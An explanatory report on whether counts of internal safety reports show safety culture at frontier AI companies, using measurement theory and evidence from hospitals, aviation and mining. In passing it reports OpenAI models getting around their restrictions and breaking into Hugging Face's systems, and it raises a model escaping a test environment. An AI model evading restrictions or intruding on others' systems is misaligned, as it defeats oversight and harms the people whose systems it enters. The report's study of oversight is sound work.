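# Internal Safety Reports as a Sign of Safety Culture at AI Companies

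## What is being counted, and why a prediction is needed

In an internal safety report, a member of staff tells their own organisation about something that is or might be dangerous. Hospitals and airlines have collected such reports for decades. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now collect them too. A board, an auditor or a regulator might hope to learn from the number of reports how seriously a company takes safety. But if one AI company logs 10 reports in a year and another logs 40, it is hard to tell from those numbers which has the better safety culture.

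Someone new to the subject would probably pick the company with 10, since 40 reports sound like 40 problems. Safety specialists often pick the company with 40. They expect staff to report more when a culture improves, because people who trust their employer to listen will mention things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Nobody yet has the data to show which view is right for AI companies.

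### The terms

*Safety culture* is the set of shared values and habits that decide how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals. The competition is essential to the definition because almost any company is careful when safety doesn't conflict with its other goals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, borrows a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" cultures, full of blame and denial, through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive ones to "generative" ones. It advises auditors to look beyond the written policies and find out whether people in the company search for hidden faults before those faults cause an incident.

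A *concern* is a worry that something is or may become unsafe, whether or not an event has occurred. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes one such concern. Two employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time.

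A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May 2026 an internal team saw early warning signs of models getting around their restrictions, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. Taken alone, what the team saw in May was a near miss. A harmful event followed later in July, when models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

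An *internal report* is a recorded concern, near miss or harmful event that a member of staff raises inside the organisation. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a procedure that produces reports that are easy to count. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) for review by the safety and alignment teams (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The two employees' emails were also internal reports, though an email to an executive may never be counted.

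An *external report* is a concern that someone takes to a regulator, court, journalist or other outsider. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that three dismissed workers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. The company disputes this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, staff can report internally to a manager, to the human resources, compliance or legal teams, or to an anonymous hotline, and they keep the right to go to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The same concern can become both an internal and an external report. For example, the emails about monitoring began as internal reports and became public when the newspaper saw them.

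Public vocabularies for AI harm use slightly different categories. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates "AI incidents", where harm has occurred, from "AI hazards", where it is still potential. Concerns and near misses are both hazards under these definitions, so a count of OECD incidents would leave them out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats how far a risk must have materialised as a choice every reporting system has to make, and lists it as one of seven dimensions on which such systems differ.

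The last term is the *reporting rate*, which is the number of internal reports divided by a measure of exposure, such as staff-years or, in a hospital, admissions. Companies can rank differently by rate than by count. If the company with 10 reports in a year has 500 staff and the company with 40 has 4,000, the smaller company has two reports per hundred staff-years and the larger has one. Staff-years are an easy measure to use for an AI company, though the number of models in testing might better reflect the opportunities for trouble. The puzzle remains even when the two companies have the same exposure, which this report assumes from here on, so the company with 40 reports also has the higher rate.

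### Why catastrophes cannot serve as the check

The usual way to check a measure is to compare it with the outcome it should predict, which psychologists call the criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who tests workers with blocks. The employer cares only whether the score predicts something useful about the worker, and can find out by waiting.

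The natural criterion for safety culture at an AI company is whether a catastrophe occurs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on extreme risks, sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. No frontier model has caused harm on that scale. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI has called its most severe event of this kind so far, fell far below that threshold.

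There are also few companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve that have published a frontier safety framework, a document setting out how a developer will handle severe risks. With only twelve companies, the check would be slow. In an invented example, six have a good culture and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, and the other six have a poor culture and a 1.5% chance. The expected number of catastrophes is 6 × 0.005 + 6 × 0.015 = 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. Each catastrophe would have a one in four chance of happening at a company with a good culture. Even a threefold difference in risk would therefore take several disasters and some decades to show up, and by then the companies would have changed greatly.

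Lesser incidents would give more cases to count, but outsiders mostly hear of them because a company looked for them and then chose to publish. OpenAI disclosed six such cases in September 2026 and told Fried and Sabin that it had previously lacked sufficient security controls to catch them. A company that never improved its controls would have had fewer cases to disclose. An incident count is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as a report count, and we would learn little from checking one against the other. Cronbach and Meehl describe this problem in psychiatry, where the criterion used to check a test can be no better than the test. They imagine a researcher who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, and then learns that the psychiatrist had rated one patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter.

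Another possibility is to grade what companies write about themselves, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* does. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or lower on risk culture. But these scores rate documents, and a company can have good habits and a thin framework, or the reverse.

### A prediction in place of an outcome

Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases where no outcome settles the question. Both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. The committee could find no adequate criterion for checking tests of traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl call such a trait a construct, meaning an attribute that researchers postulate and assume test scores reflect. They had people in mind, but their logic also applies to safety culture, which is an attribute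 of organisations. However, there are far fewer frontier AI companies to study than the hundreds of students a psychologist can test.

On their account, clarifying what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the whole system of laws a nomological network. Trochim explains in *The Nomological Network* that "nomological" comes from Greek and means "lawful". A link in the network may join two observable quantities, two constructs, or a construct and an observable quantity. Some links must reach things people can observe, because otherwise no observation could count against the theory.

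Their worked example shows how the method runs. A test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Does it measure proneness to anxiety? Perhaps it measures academic ambition, because ambitious students would sweat too. So the researcher asks what else should be true of an anxiety test, and looks:

- Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is.
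- They correlate 0.55 with how badly a student's thinking suffers under painful electric shock, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale.
- They have almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or values, which they probably would have if the test measured ambition.

None of these findings is decisive, but together they support the anxiety interpretation and make the rival one hard to defend. The quantities in the list are *expected correlates*, which according to theory should rise or fall with the trait (or, like social class, have no relationship to it).

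The network has to be explicit enough to yield a definite prediction before the data are collected. Anyone who then changes the theory to fit a surprising result needs new data to test the revised version. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "Rationalization is not construct validation". Report counts invite this sort of rationalisation because a company can attribute a rise to its openness and a fall to its safer systems. If either change can be read as good news, the count provides no evidence about safety culture.

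A small network for safety culture at an AI company might contain the following.

| Quantity | Can anyone observe it? | Expected direction as safety culture improves |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to report: the probability that a person who has noticed a reportable event reports it | Not directly | Up |
| Number of reportable events | Only in part | Down |
| Share of staff who tell an anonymous survey that they could raise a concern safely | Yes | Up |
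| Time between a warning and a response | Yes, from inside the company | Down |
| Reporting rate | Yes, from inside the company | Disputed |

The reporting rate differs from the other measures because culture affects it in two opposing ways. A better culture makes people more willing to report, which raises the rate, but it should also mean that fewer things go wrong, which lowers it. Whether a better culture predicts a higher or lower rate depends on which effect is larger, and common sense is unreliable here. Researchers in other industries have found a *reporting paradox*, in which better-run groups record more errors because they notice and admit more of them.

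Two people can look at the same strong correlation and draw opposite conclusions. Cronbach and Meehl write that high correlations may count for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory around the construct, and that public validation is impossible unless the users of a measure accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it does not. The same problem affects safety culture. Someone who thinks of it mainly as discipline (few things go wrong) and someone who thinks of it mainly as candour (people speak up) will disagree about the company with 40 reports even if they agree on every fact.

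Success would also be a matter of degree. In another of their examples, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which is by definition unrelated to creativity. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. The test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, so a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36%. The relevant share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. Likewise, if a reporting rate correlated 0.40 with how recently a company had installed its reporting software, and software age had nothing to do with culture, about a sixth of the variation between companies would be irrelevant for that reason alone.

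All this is demanding, and even psychologists often skip it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid. Wide use of a questionnaire or count labelled "safety culture" does not show that it measures safety culture.

### When the prediction fails

Suppose researchers predict that companies with better safety culture will have higher reporting rates. They rank the twelve companies by an anonymous staff survey and find no relation between the ranking and the reporting rates. The prediction rested on a chain of assumptions, and in Cronbach and Meehl's words "any link in the chain may be wrong", so this result alone doesn't show that reporting rates are worthless as a sign of culture. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish three possibilities when a prediction fails.

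- **The measure is at fault.** The reporting rate does not reflect safety culture. It might reflect how convenient the reporting form is.
- **The theory is at fault.** The rate may be a perfectly good measure of something, while the network around it is wrong. Perhaps culture reduces events about as much as it raises willingness to report, so that the two effects cancel. Or perhaps "safety culture" is really two traits, candour and discipline, that do not move together.
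- **The study is at fault.** Twelve companies may be too few to show a real relation, or one of them may have opened a new hotline halfway through the year.

The staff survey could also be wrong. When two measures of the same thing disagree, we cannot tell from the disagreement which one is wrong.

If a prediction fails when a great deal of varied, independent evidence supports the theory, the failure counts mainly against the measure. If the measure has the better record, the theory has to change. Cronbach and Meehl thought most cases in the psychology of their day fell somewhere between these two. Safety culture at AI companies is a harder case, because neither the theory nor any measure of it has much of a record. One failed prediction would show that the link between theory and measure is unreliable, but not which of them to revise. Testing several predictions that depend on different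 parts of the network would do more to locate the error.

Cronbach and Meehl give separate advice to people who only want to use a measure. A researcher may take a chance on repairing the theory, but a user needs evidence that the measure works, and until then its scores are at best a source of suggestions to confirm by other means. A board that pays managers by the number of reports, or a regulator that ranks companies by it, would be relying on that number much more than this advice allows.

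People who disagree about the company with 40 reports therefore disagree about which network is right, and they take three main positions. The first is that the company has the healthier culture, because its staff notice more problems and feel free to report them. The second is that it has more reports because more is going wrong. The third is that the counts of 40 and 10 can't be used to compare the companies' cultures, because differences in what companies record and how they collect it are large enough to hide any difference in culture.

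## The case that more reports mean a healthier culture

People who think the company with 40 reports has the healthier culture can argue that it reports a larger share of its problems. The number of reports equals the number of reportable events multiplied by the *capture rate*, the share of those events that ends up in the reporting system. Suppose the company with 40 reports had 50 reportable events and captured 80% of them, while the company with 10 had 100 events and captured 10%. The first company would have four times as many reports but half as many events, and the second company's board would be unaware of 90 events.

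The example only shows that this could happen. It is likely to happen in general only if capture rates differ between organisations by more than event rates do, and a good culture raises capture rates. Most of the evidence for this comes from hospitals and aviation.

### Eight hospital units

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, a doctoral student at Harvard, joined a group of researchers measuring how often hospitals make mistakes with drugs. She was to find out whether better teamwork meant fewer errors. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, an extract from her 2023 book, she recounts that the idea came from a NASA study of fatigue. The researchers had put twenty two-person crews in a flight simulator. Tired pilots made more mistakes individually, but the tired crews had just spent days flying together, and as teams they made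 fewer errors than rested crews. Edmondson expected better teamwork to mean fewer errors in hospitals too.

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of Edmondson's 1996 paper, describes a study of drug errors in eight randomly selected units at two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained medical investigators looked for errors by reviewing patients' charts and visiting the units every day, and by collecting confidential written reports from staff. They counted both errors that harmed a patient and errors that could have, then divided the total by patient days. Edmondson separately sent a survey about the units to 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

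Edmondson found the opposite of what she expected. Error rates ran from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and the units that staff rated highly had the higher rates. She used rank-order correlations, which compare the units' positions in two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The error rate correlated 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached staff, 0.74 with the quality of relationships in the unit, and 0.76 with how well members thought the unit performed. The relation became slightly stronger when she adjusted for the possibility that the better teams had sicker patients.

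Her explanation was that the good teams were more willing to admit mistakes but did not make more of them. She argued that the error rate the investigators detected depended both on how many errors people made and on how willing they were to report them.

The investigators found errors by reading charts as well as from voluntary reports, so popular retellings are loose when they say, as they often do, that the better teams "reported" more errors. Chart review depends less on whether nurses speak up. If willingness to report is behind the pattern, the relation should be strong for errors known only from voluntary reports and weaker for errors that chart review also found. In a note to the paper, Edmondson gives the correlations with coaching as 0.79 for the first group and 0.31 for the second, which was not statistically significant. Errors known only from voluntary reports are the closest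 thing in the study to what an AI company would count, so this comparison is more useful here than the headline result.

Bad reactions to drugs that occur without any error provide a further check. Their rate was unrelated to the unit ratings. If the investigators had just looked harder in the well-run units, they would probably have found more of these reactions there too. This check serves the same purpose as social class in Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety example.

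Edmondson had come up with her explanation only after seeing the data. Lucian Leape, the surgeon who had brought her into the project, was very sceptical at first because it implied that his study undercounted errors. She therefore hired a research assistant, Andy Molinsky, without telling him the error rates, the survey scores or her hypothesis. He spent several days in each of the eight units, talked to staff, and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The manager of the unit he ranked as most open thought staff needed a "nonpunitive environment". In a unit at the authoritarian end, a nurse recalled that her manager had put her "on trial" after she harmed a patient. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) adds that managers in the punitive units usually wore business suits, while those in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

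Edmondson's 2023 account describes Molinsky's ranking as nearly perfectly correlated with the error rates. The 1996 paper more cautiously calls the match "strikingly consistent" and notes that one unit was "noticeably out of place". The book also says that error rates were higher where staff believed a mistake would not be held against them. The correlation was in that direction, but at 0.44 it was not significant. The correlation with willingness to report was 0.55, also not significant. These two measures are the closest to what the theory is about, so it is awkward for the theory that they correlated less strongly with error rates than ratings of the manager's coaching did.

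With eight units, though, these figures are all imprecise. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from roughly zero to 0.95. The gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could also easily be due to chance.

Even a larger sample would not have revealed the true number of errors. Edmondson wrote that "actual errors are confounded inextricably with detected errors" in a study like hers. She suspected that open units also make fewer errors, but said that her data could not show it. She concluded only that willingness to report varies with how open a unit's leaders seem to be. That could be true even if the open units were making more errors.

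She also found these differences between wards of the same hospital. She told Harvard Magazine that the effect occurs within small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depends heavily on particular doctors and nurse managers. If AI companies are similar, a single count for a whole company could be misleading. Most of the 40 reports might come from two candid teams, while a third team with a frightening manager sends none.

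### Why people report

Edmondson's study suggests that openness and recorded errors go together. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in hazardous industries, gives a general explanation of why they should. An organisation that has had no disasters easily stops worrying about them, a problem that frontier AI companies share. Reason thinks the best way to stay wary, and perhaps the only way, is to collect and study data on incidents and near misses. He says an organisation that does this has an informed culture, which for his purposes is a safety culture.

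The data have to come from the people in contact with the hazards. So the organisation needs a *reporting culture*, in which people are prepared to report their errors and near misses, and this in turn depends on how it handles blame. (Reason's other two ingredients are a flexible culture, where authority can pass to the experts on the spot in an emergency, and a learning culture, where managers act on what the data show.)

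Reason treats reporting as part of safety culture, whereas Edmondson's data show only that the two go together. If Reason is right, a company whose staff don't report has a poor safety culture for that reason alone, whatever else it does well. This strengthens the link between reports and culture, but to the extent that "good safety culture" just means "people report things", the two rise together by definition. A sceptic who thinks of safety culture mainly as discipline then has no reason to be persuaded.

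Reason is realistic about how much there is to overcome. Filing a report is extra work, staff may doubt that anyone will act on it, and many people would rather forget what happened. Above all, they fear getting themselves or their colleagues into trouble. From two successful aviation programmes he drew five conditions that affect how many reports come in and how good they are:

- Reporters have protection from discipline, as far as is practicable.
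- The people who handle a report keep the reporter's identity confidential or remove it.
- The department that collects reports is separate from anyone who can punish the reporter.
- Reporters get quick and useful feedback.
- The report is easy to make.

Sheryl Chappell of NASA and Mike O'Leary of British Airways, whose work Reason relied on, warned that disciplining even one person because of a report could stop people from submitting useful ones. If they are right, the number of reports can fall sharply in a month when the hazards have not changed.

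Protection from discipline has limits. Reason thought a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable, because some acts, such as sabotage or reckless rule-breaking, deserve punishment, and staff would not find a blanket amnesty credible. He wanted a *just culture*, in which people are encouraged to report but also know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. One way to draw that line is Neil Johnston's substitution test, under which there is no point in blaming an individual if someone with similar training and experience, in the same position and seeing events as they looked at the time, would probably have done the same thing. A rule like this lets staff work out in advance what will happen to them if they own up.

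### Reporting in aviation

The best-known attempt to meet these conditions is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces it to a crash in December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance as they approached Dulles airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots about the incident but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

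The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to pay for such a system and asked NASA to run it. The FAA said its own role as regulator and enforcer would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Operations began in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others send in reports voluntarily, and an analyst removes anything that could identify the sender. The programme's director told the business aviation association NBAA (2012) that the programme had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports.

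Reporters also get limited immunity. Under the terms that Reason quotes, the FAA could still find that a pilot had violated a regulation, but it would impose no fine and suspend no certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days.

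The system received about 400 reports a month at the start and more than 30,000 in all of 1995. NASA says it now usually receives over 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots.

These figures show that people will report in very large numbers, including on their own mistakes, when the terms are right. But the 25-fold increase since 1976 doesn't mean that flying is 25 times as dangerous or that the culture is 25 times as good. The figures are counts, not rates, and there is much more flying than there was. New groups have also joined, such as drone operators, who now have their own form.

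Immunity also gives people a selfish reason to report. The FAA acknowledges that some reporters want to reduce their culpability after breaking a rule, though it thinks this is becoming the exception. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with infractions, so self-protection may have played some part in up to 58%. Reason probably would not have minded, because he thought that organisational cultures are shaped mainly by shared practices, which managers can change. On that view, a rule that gets people to report improves the culture. Someone who cares more about values could reply that the rule has changed little besides people's incentives.

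ASRS reports go to an outside body, so they are not strictly internal. British Airways offers a closer parallel. In 1990 it set up a system of air safety reports, which are not anonymous, and told crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over an incident they reported. It made an exception for risks that no reasonably prudent employee would have taken. Reason reports that the rate of filing more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, and that the number of reports the airline classed as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995.

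That combination is good evidence for the view. If reports had trebled because more was going wrong, the severe ones should have risen too. A growing reluctance to report should have reduced the total. The simplest explanation is that pilots were reporting more minor events while serious ones became rarer. But the data come from a single airline that graded its own reports, and a change in how strictly its analysts assigned risk categories could have produced some of the fall in severe reports.

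Reason's other example is less encouraging. In a Swedish study, mostly of accidents to individual workers, a new incident reporting scheme produced more suggestions for improvement but did not significantly reduce the accident rate. In a follow-up, after participants were trained to recognise critical incidents, the severity of injuries fell by 56% but the frequency of accidents did not fall. Reason concluded that people need to be clear about what counts as an incident. The study also shows that a reporting scheme can succeed in collecting suggestions without making accidents rarer.

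Many aviation specialists are now suspicious when reports decline. In 2025, reports to an Air Charter Safety Foundation programme fell (AIN, 2025). The foundation said there could be innocent reasons, such as the end of winter weather and holiday traffic, or good ones, such as better compliance and improved safety. But it cautioned that employees might be taking part less. AIN, an aviation news outlet, thought this could be the likelier explanation, because ASRS was still receiving an average of 11,000 reports a month.

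This caution is sensible, but it has to apply to both rises and falls in reporting. Attributing every rise to candour and every fall to silence is what Cronbach and Meehl called rationalisation. AIN avoided this by checking a second source of reports, which could have shown a similar fall but did not.

### Reporting rates in English hospitals

While Edmondson compared eight units, Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, compared every acute hospital in England. A national agency had been collecting hospitals' reports of patient safety incidents since November 2003. The researchers tracked each hospital's reporting rate for its first 18 months in the system, then looked for relationships between these rates and other data on the hospitals.

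Incident reporting rates in National Health Service hospitals rose steadily. Hospitals with higher rates tended to score better on safety culture and incident reporting in the NHS staff survey, and to get better risk-management ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handles negligence claims against hospitals. Slips, trips and falls also made up a smaller share of their reports. Because a patient's fall is hard to overlook, this suggests that these hospitals were picking up types of incident that others missed.

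This comes close to the test that Cronbach and Meehl recommend. In theory, the reporting rate and the staff survey should both reflect safety culture, and they do rise together across a whole country's hospitals. But the two measures are not completely independent. Part of the survey data was about incident reporting itself, and an assessor who rates a hospital's risk management is likely to be impressed by frequent reporting. The rise over 18 months is also weaker evidence about culture than it seems, because rates increased with the time since a hospital connected to the reporting system, and staff may just have been getting used to it.

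Hutchinson and colleagues found no apparent association between hospitals' reporting rates and their standardised mortality ratios, which compare the deaths in a hospital with the number expected given its patients. This gives each side some evidence against the other, since one might expect hospitals with many reports to have more deaths if they were dangerous and fewer if they were especially safe. But most hospital deaths probably have little to do with the kind of incident that staff report, in which case mortality is too blunt a measure to settle the question.

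The lack of any association with data from other safety-related reporting systems is a bigger problem for the view. If staff at some hospitals are generally more candid, that should show in whatever system they use. The other systems may have covered events too different for any relation to appear. If they didn't, a hospital's reporting rate may depend as much on the particular system as on the hospital's culture.

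English regulators treated low reporting as a fault. *Report shows flaws in safety reporting* (Digital Health, 2009) covers a Healthcare Commission review that found inadequate levels of incident reporting in many trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals. A few days earlier, the National Patient Safety Agency had announced it was publishing incident reports from every trust. A trust with few reports could no longer assume that the public would never see its figures, or that officials would see them as a good sign.

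### What hospital staff say in surveys

Researchers have also asked hospital staff about culture and reporting, mostly with the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, a questionnaire from a US government agency. It scores aspects of culture such as teamwork and openness, and has two measures of reporting. The first is the number of reports the respondent has filed in the past year. According to *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, the second, "frequency of events reported", asks how often staff report mistakes that were caught in time, mistakes that could not have harmed the patient, and mistakes that could have but did not. This second measure is therefore close to a staff estimate of the capture rate for near misses.

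For *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, El-Jardali, Dimassi and colleagues (2011) gave an Arabic translation of the survey to 6,807 staff at 68 Lebanese hospitals. All ten aspects of culture correlated positively with the frequency measure, with correlations from 0.11 for staffing to 0.38 for feedback and communication about errors. The results were different for the number of reports staff had filed themselves. The table shows five of the ten aspects.

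| Aspect of culture | Correlation with how often staff say events get reported | Mean score (out of 5), filed no reports | Filed 1 to 5 | Filed more than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and communication about errors | 0.38 | 3.90 | 3.97 | 4.08 |
| Communication openness | 0.27 | 3.62 | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| Management support for safety | 0.24 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Handoffs and transitions between staff | 0.16 | 3.40 | 3.34 | 3.19 |
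| Non-punitive response to error | 0.12 | 2.58 | 2.62 | 2.74 |

The differences along each row are small. People who had filed more than five reports scored feedback 0.18 points higher than people who had filed none, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation. People who had filed more reports tended to score handoffs lower. After El-Jardali and colleagues adjusted for other factors, a one-point increase in the feedback score was associated with 17% higher odds of being in a higher category for reports filed, and a one-point increase in the handoffs score with 21% lower odds. We would expect this pattern if people file more reports both when they feel listened to and when more goes wrong at shift changes.

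Culture tracks the frequency measure much better than the number of reports filed, likely in part because the frequency measure is an opinion. Each person gives it on the same form as all their other opinions, and someone who is content with the hospital may score everything generously. El-Jardali and colleagues recognise this risk and tried to reduce it with clear questions and a promise of anonymity. The number of reports filed also comes from memory, but general goodwill is less likely to affect it.

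The number of reports a person files is also a flawed measure, because it depends heavily on their job. Almost 30% of quality and safety staff had filed more than five reports, against 6% of nurses. So the flat rows in the table do not refute the claim that hospitals with better cultures have higher reporting rates, because that claim is about organisations rather than individuals. Quality and safety staff, who may know the reporting system best, also gave the lowest average score for how often events get reported, 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.89 among nurses.

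Surveys in Saudi Arabia give a similarly mixed picture. *Improving patient safety culture in Saudi Arabia (2012–2015)* again found that feedback about errors predicted the frequency measure. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture at King Abdulaziz Medical City* found that most aspects of culture predicted it among nurses, but openness and non-punitive response to error did not, though Reason's theory would rank them among the strongest predictors. In *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah*, nurses who had reported more than 21 events, the highest category, were the least happy with the culture. The odds of rating it well were 4.6 times as high among nurses who had reported none as among this group.

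Together, the surveys support Reason's claim about feedback more than his claim about blame. Staff who hear what came of earlier reports say that more gets reported, but the link between reporting and fear of punishment is weak or absent. Fear may matter most to people who have made a serious error, and questions about routine near misses may not capture this.

### The view in the EU's code for AI

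The idea that reports are a healthy sign has reached AI policy. Measure 8.3 in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the measure's examples include leaders who set the right tone, staff with enough independence to assess risks without bias, and "internal reporting channels that are used and responded to appropriately". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists periodically telling employees about the whistleblower protection policy and allowing them to challenge decisions.

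Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

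The code's example is more modest than the claim that 40 reports are better than 10, because a company with either number could say that staff use its channels. A company with no reports would struggle to say so. The evidence from hospitals and aviation gives good grounds for suspicion of a company with none, since no large organisation doing difficult work goes a year without a near miss. The code also covers what happens after a report, which fits the survey results on feedback. By that standard, a company that answered all of its 10 reports would have a better case than one that left most of its 40 unread.

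Aviation's experience may not carry over to AI companies. NASA (2017) says that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. A typical ASRS report describes a hazard or the reporter's own mistake, which immunity makes safe to admit. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring were objecting to a decision by executives, and immunity for honest mistakes does not protect someone in that position. Reason also held that the people who collect reports should be separate from those who can punish, which is hard to arrange when reports go to a manager or human resources, as OpenAI's policy allows. An anonymous hotline comes closer to meeting this condition, but O'Leary and Chappell pointed out that analysts cannot question an anonymous reporter and that some managers will dismiss such reports as the work of troublemakers.

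## The case that more reports mean more trouble

People who distrust the company with 40 reports point out that reports usually describe real problems. If staff keep reporting that models got around their restrictions or that someone skipped a test, those things most likely happened. A good safety culture is meant to prevent such events, so a company that has one should have fewer of them. On this view, the company with 10 reports is probably safer, and a rising count is bad news until someone shows otherwise.

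The company with 40 reports had fewer events than the company with 10 only if its capture rate was more than four times as high. If it captured half of its events, it had 80, and the other company must have captured less than an eighth of its own. That is possible, but anyone who claims a fourfold difference in candour needs evidence for it, and a fourfold difference in how often things go wrong might be just as easy to believe.

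### Near misses as warnings

A rise in reports can also be worrying when nobody has been hurt. If near misses and accidents have the same causes, which one occurs is a matter of luck, and the ratio between them is roughly stable, then near misses are *precursors*, and an organisation that has more of them should expect more accidents.

This argument goes back to H. W. Heinrich, whose book on industrial accidents first appeared in 1931. From about 50,000 incidents, he concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 events with no injury. If this ratio, usually drawn as a triangle with the major injury at the top, held exactly, a factory whose near misses rose from 300 to 600 a year should expect two major injuries a year instead of one. A fixed ratio would be useful to an AI company, which has no catastrophes to count but may have many near misses. The warning signs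 that OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in fit the idea.

The best evidence linking more reports to more trouble comes from mining. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Mines averaged 1.21 events without injury per 200,000 hours worked (about 100 full-time workers for a year) in the year before a year with a death, compared with 0.18 before a year without one.

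Each additional event without injury at a mine was associated with 8% higher odds of a death there the following year. Much of this was due to size, because mines with more workers have more incidents of every kind. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for other kinds of incident, the figure was 2%, which was still statistically significant. Each permanently disabling injury was associated with 6.6 times the odds of a death before the adjustment and 1.37 times after it. The model did not adjust for the type of mine, so part of the remaining link may exist only because more dangerous types of mine have both more near misses and more deaths.

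The mining data also differ from an AI company's reports in that federal rules list events a mine must report even if nobody is hurt, such as an unplanned roof fall, a failure of hoisting equipment or a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes after someone discovers it. These events are hard to overlook or hide, so the number reported depends relatively little on whether miners feel free to speak. The study therefore supports the claim that near misses warn of deaths, but not the further claim that a rise in voluntary reports means a rise in near misses.

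### The trouble with a fixed ratio

Few safety researchers would now defend 300 to 29 to 1 as a law. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried to find the original research and could not. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of Heinrich's book, said that he and his co-author had relied entirely on the earlier editions. As a result, nobody can check how Heinrich gathered or sorted his incidents.

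The main objection is that minor and severe accidents often have different causes, so reducing one kind may not reduce the other in proportion. Manuele describes a plant where a toxic gas detection system had been deteriorating for years. An auditor recommended replacing it, but management refused and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Supervisors let people enter the area without testing the air, and eventually someone died. Counting cut fingers and twisted ankles would not have revealed this danger, though a separate count of the frequent calls to repair the detection system might have. Similarly, a hundred reports of a chatbot being rude to customers would be little help in judging whether a model could break out of a test environment.

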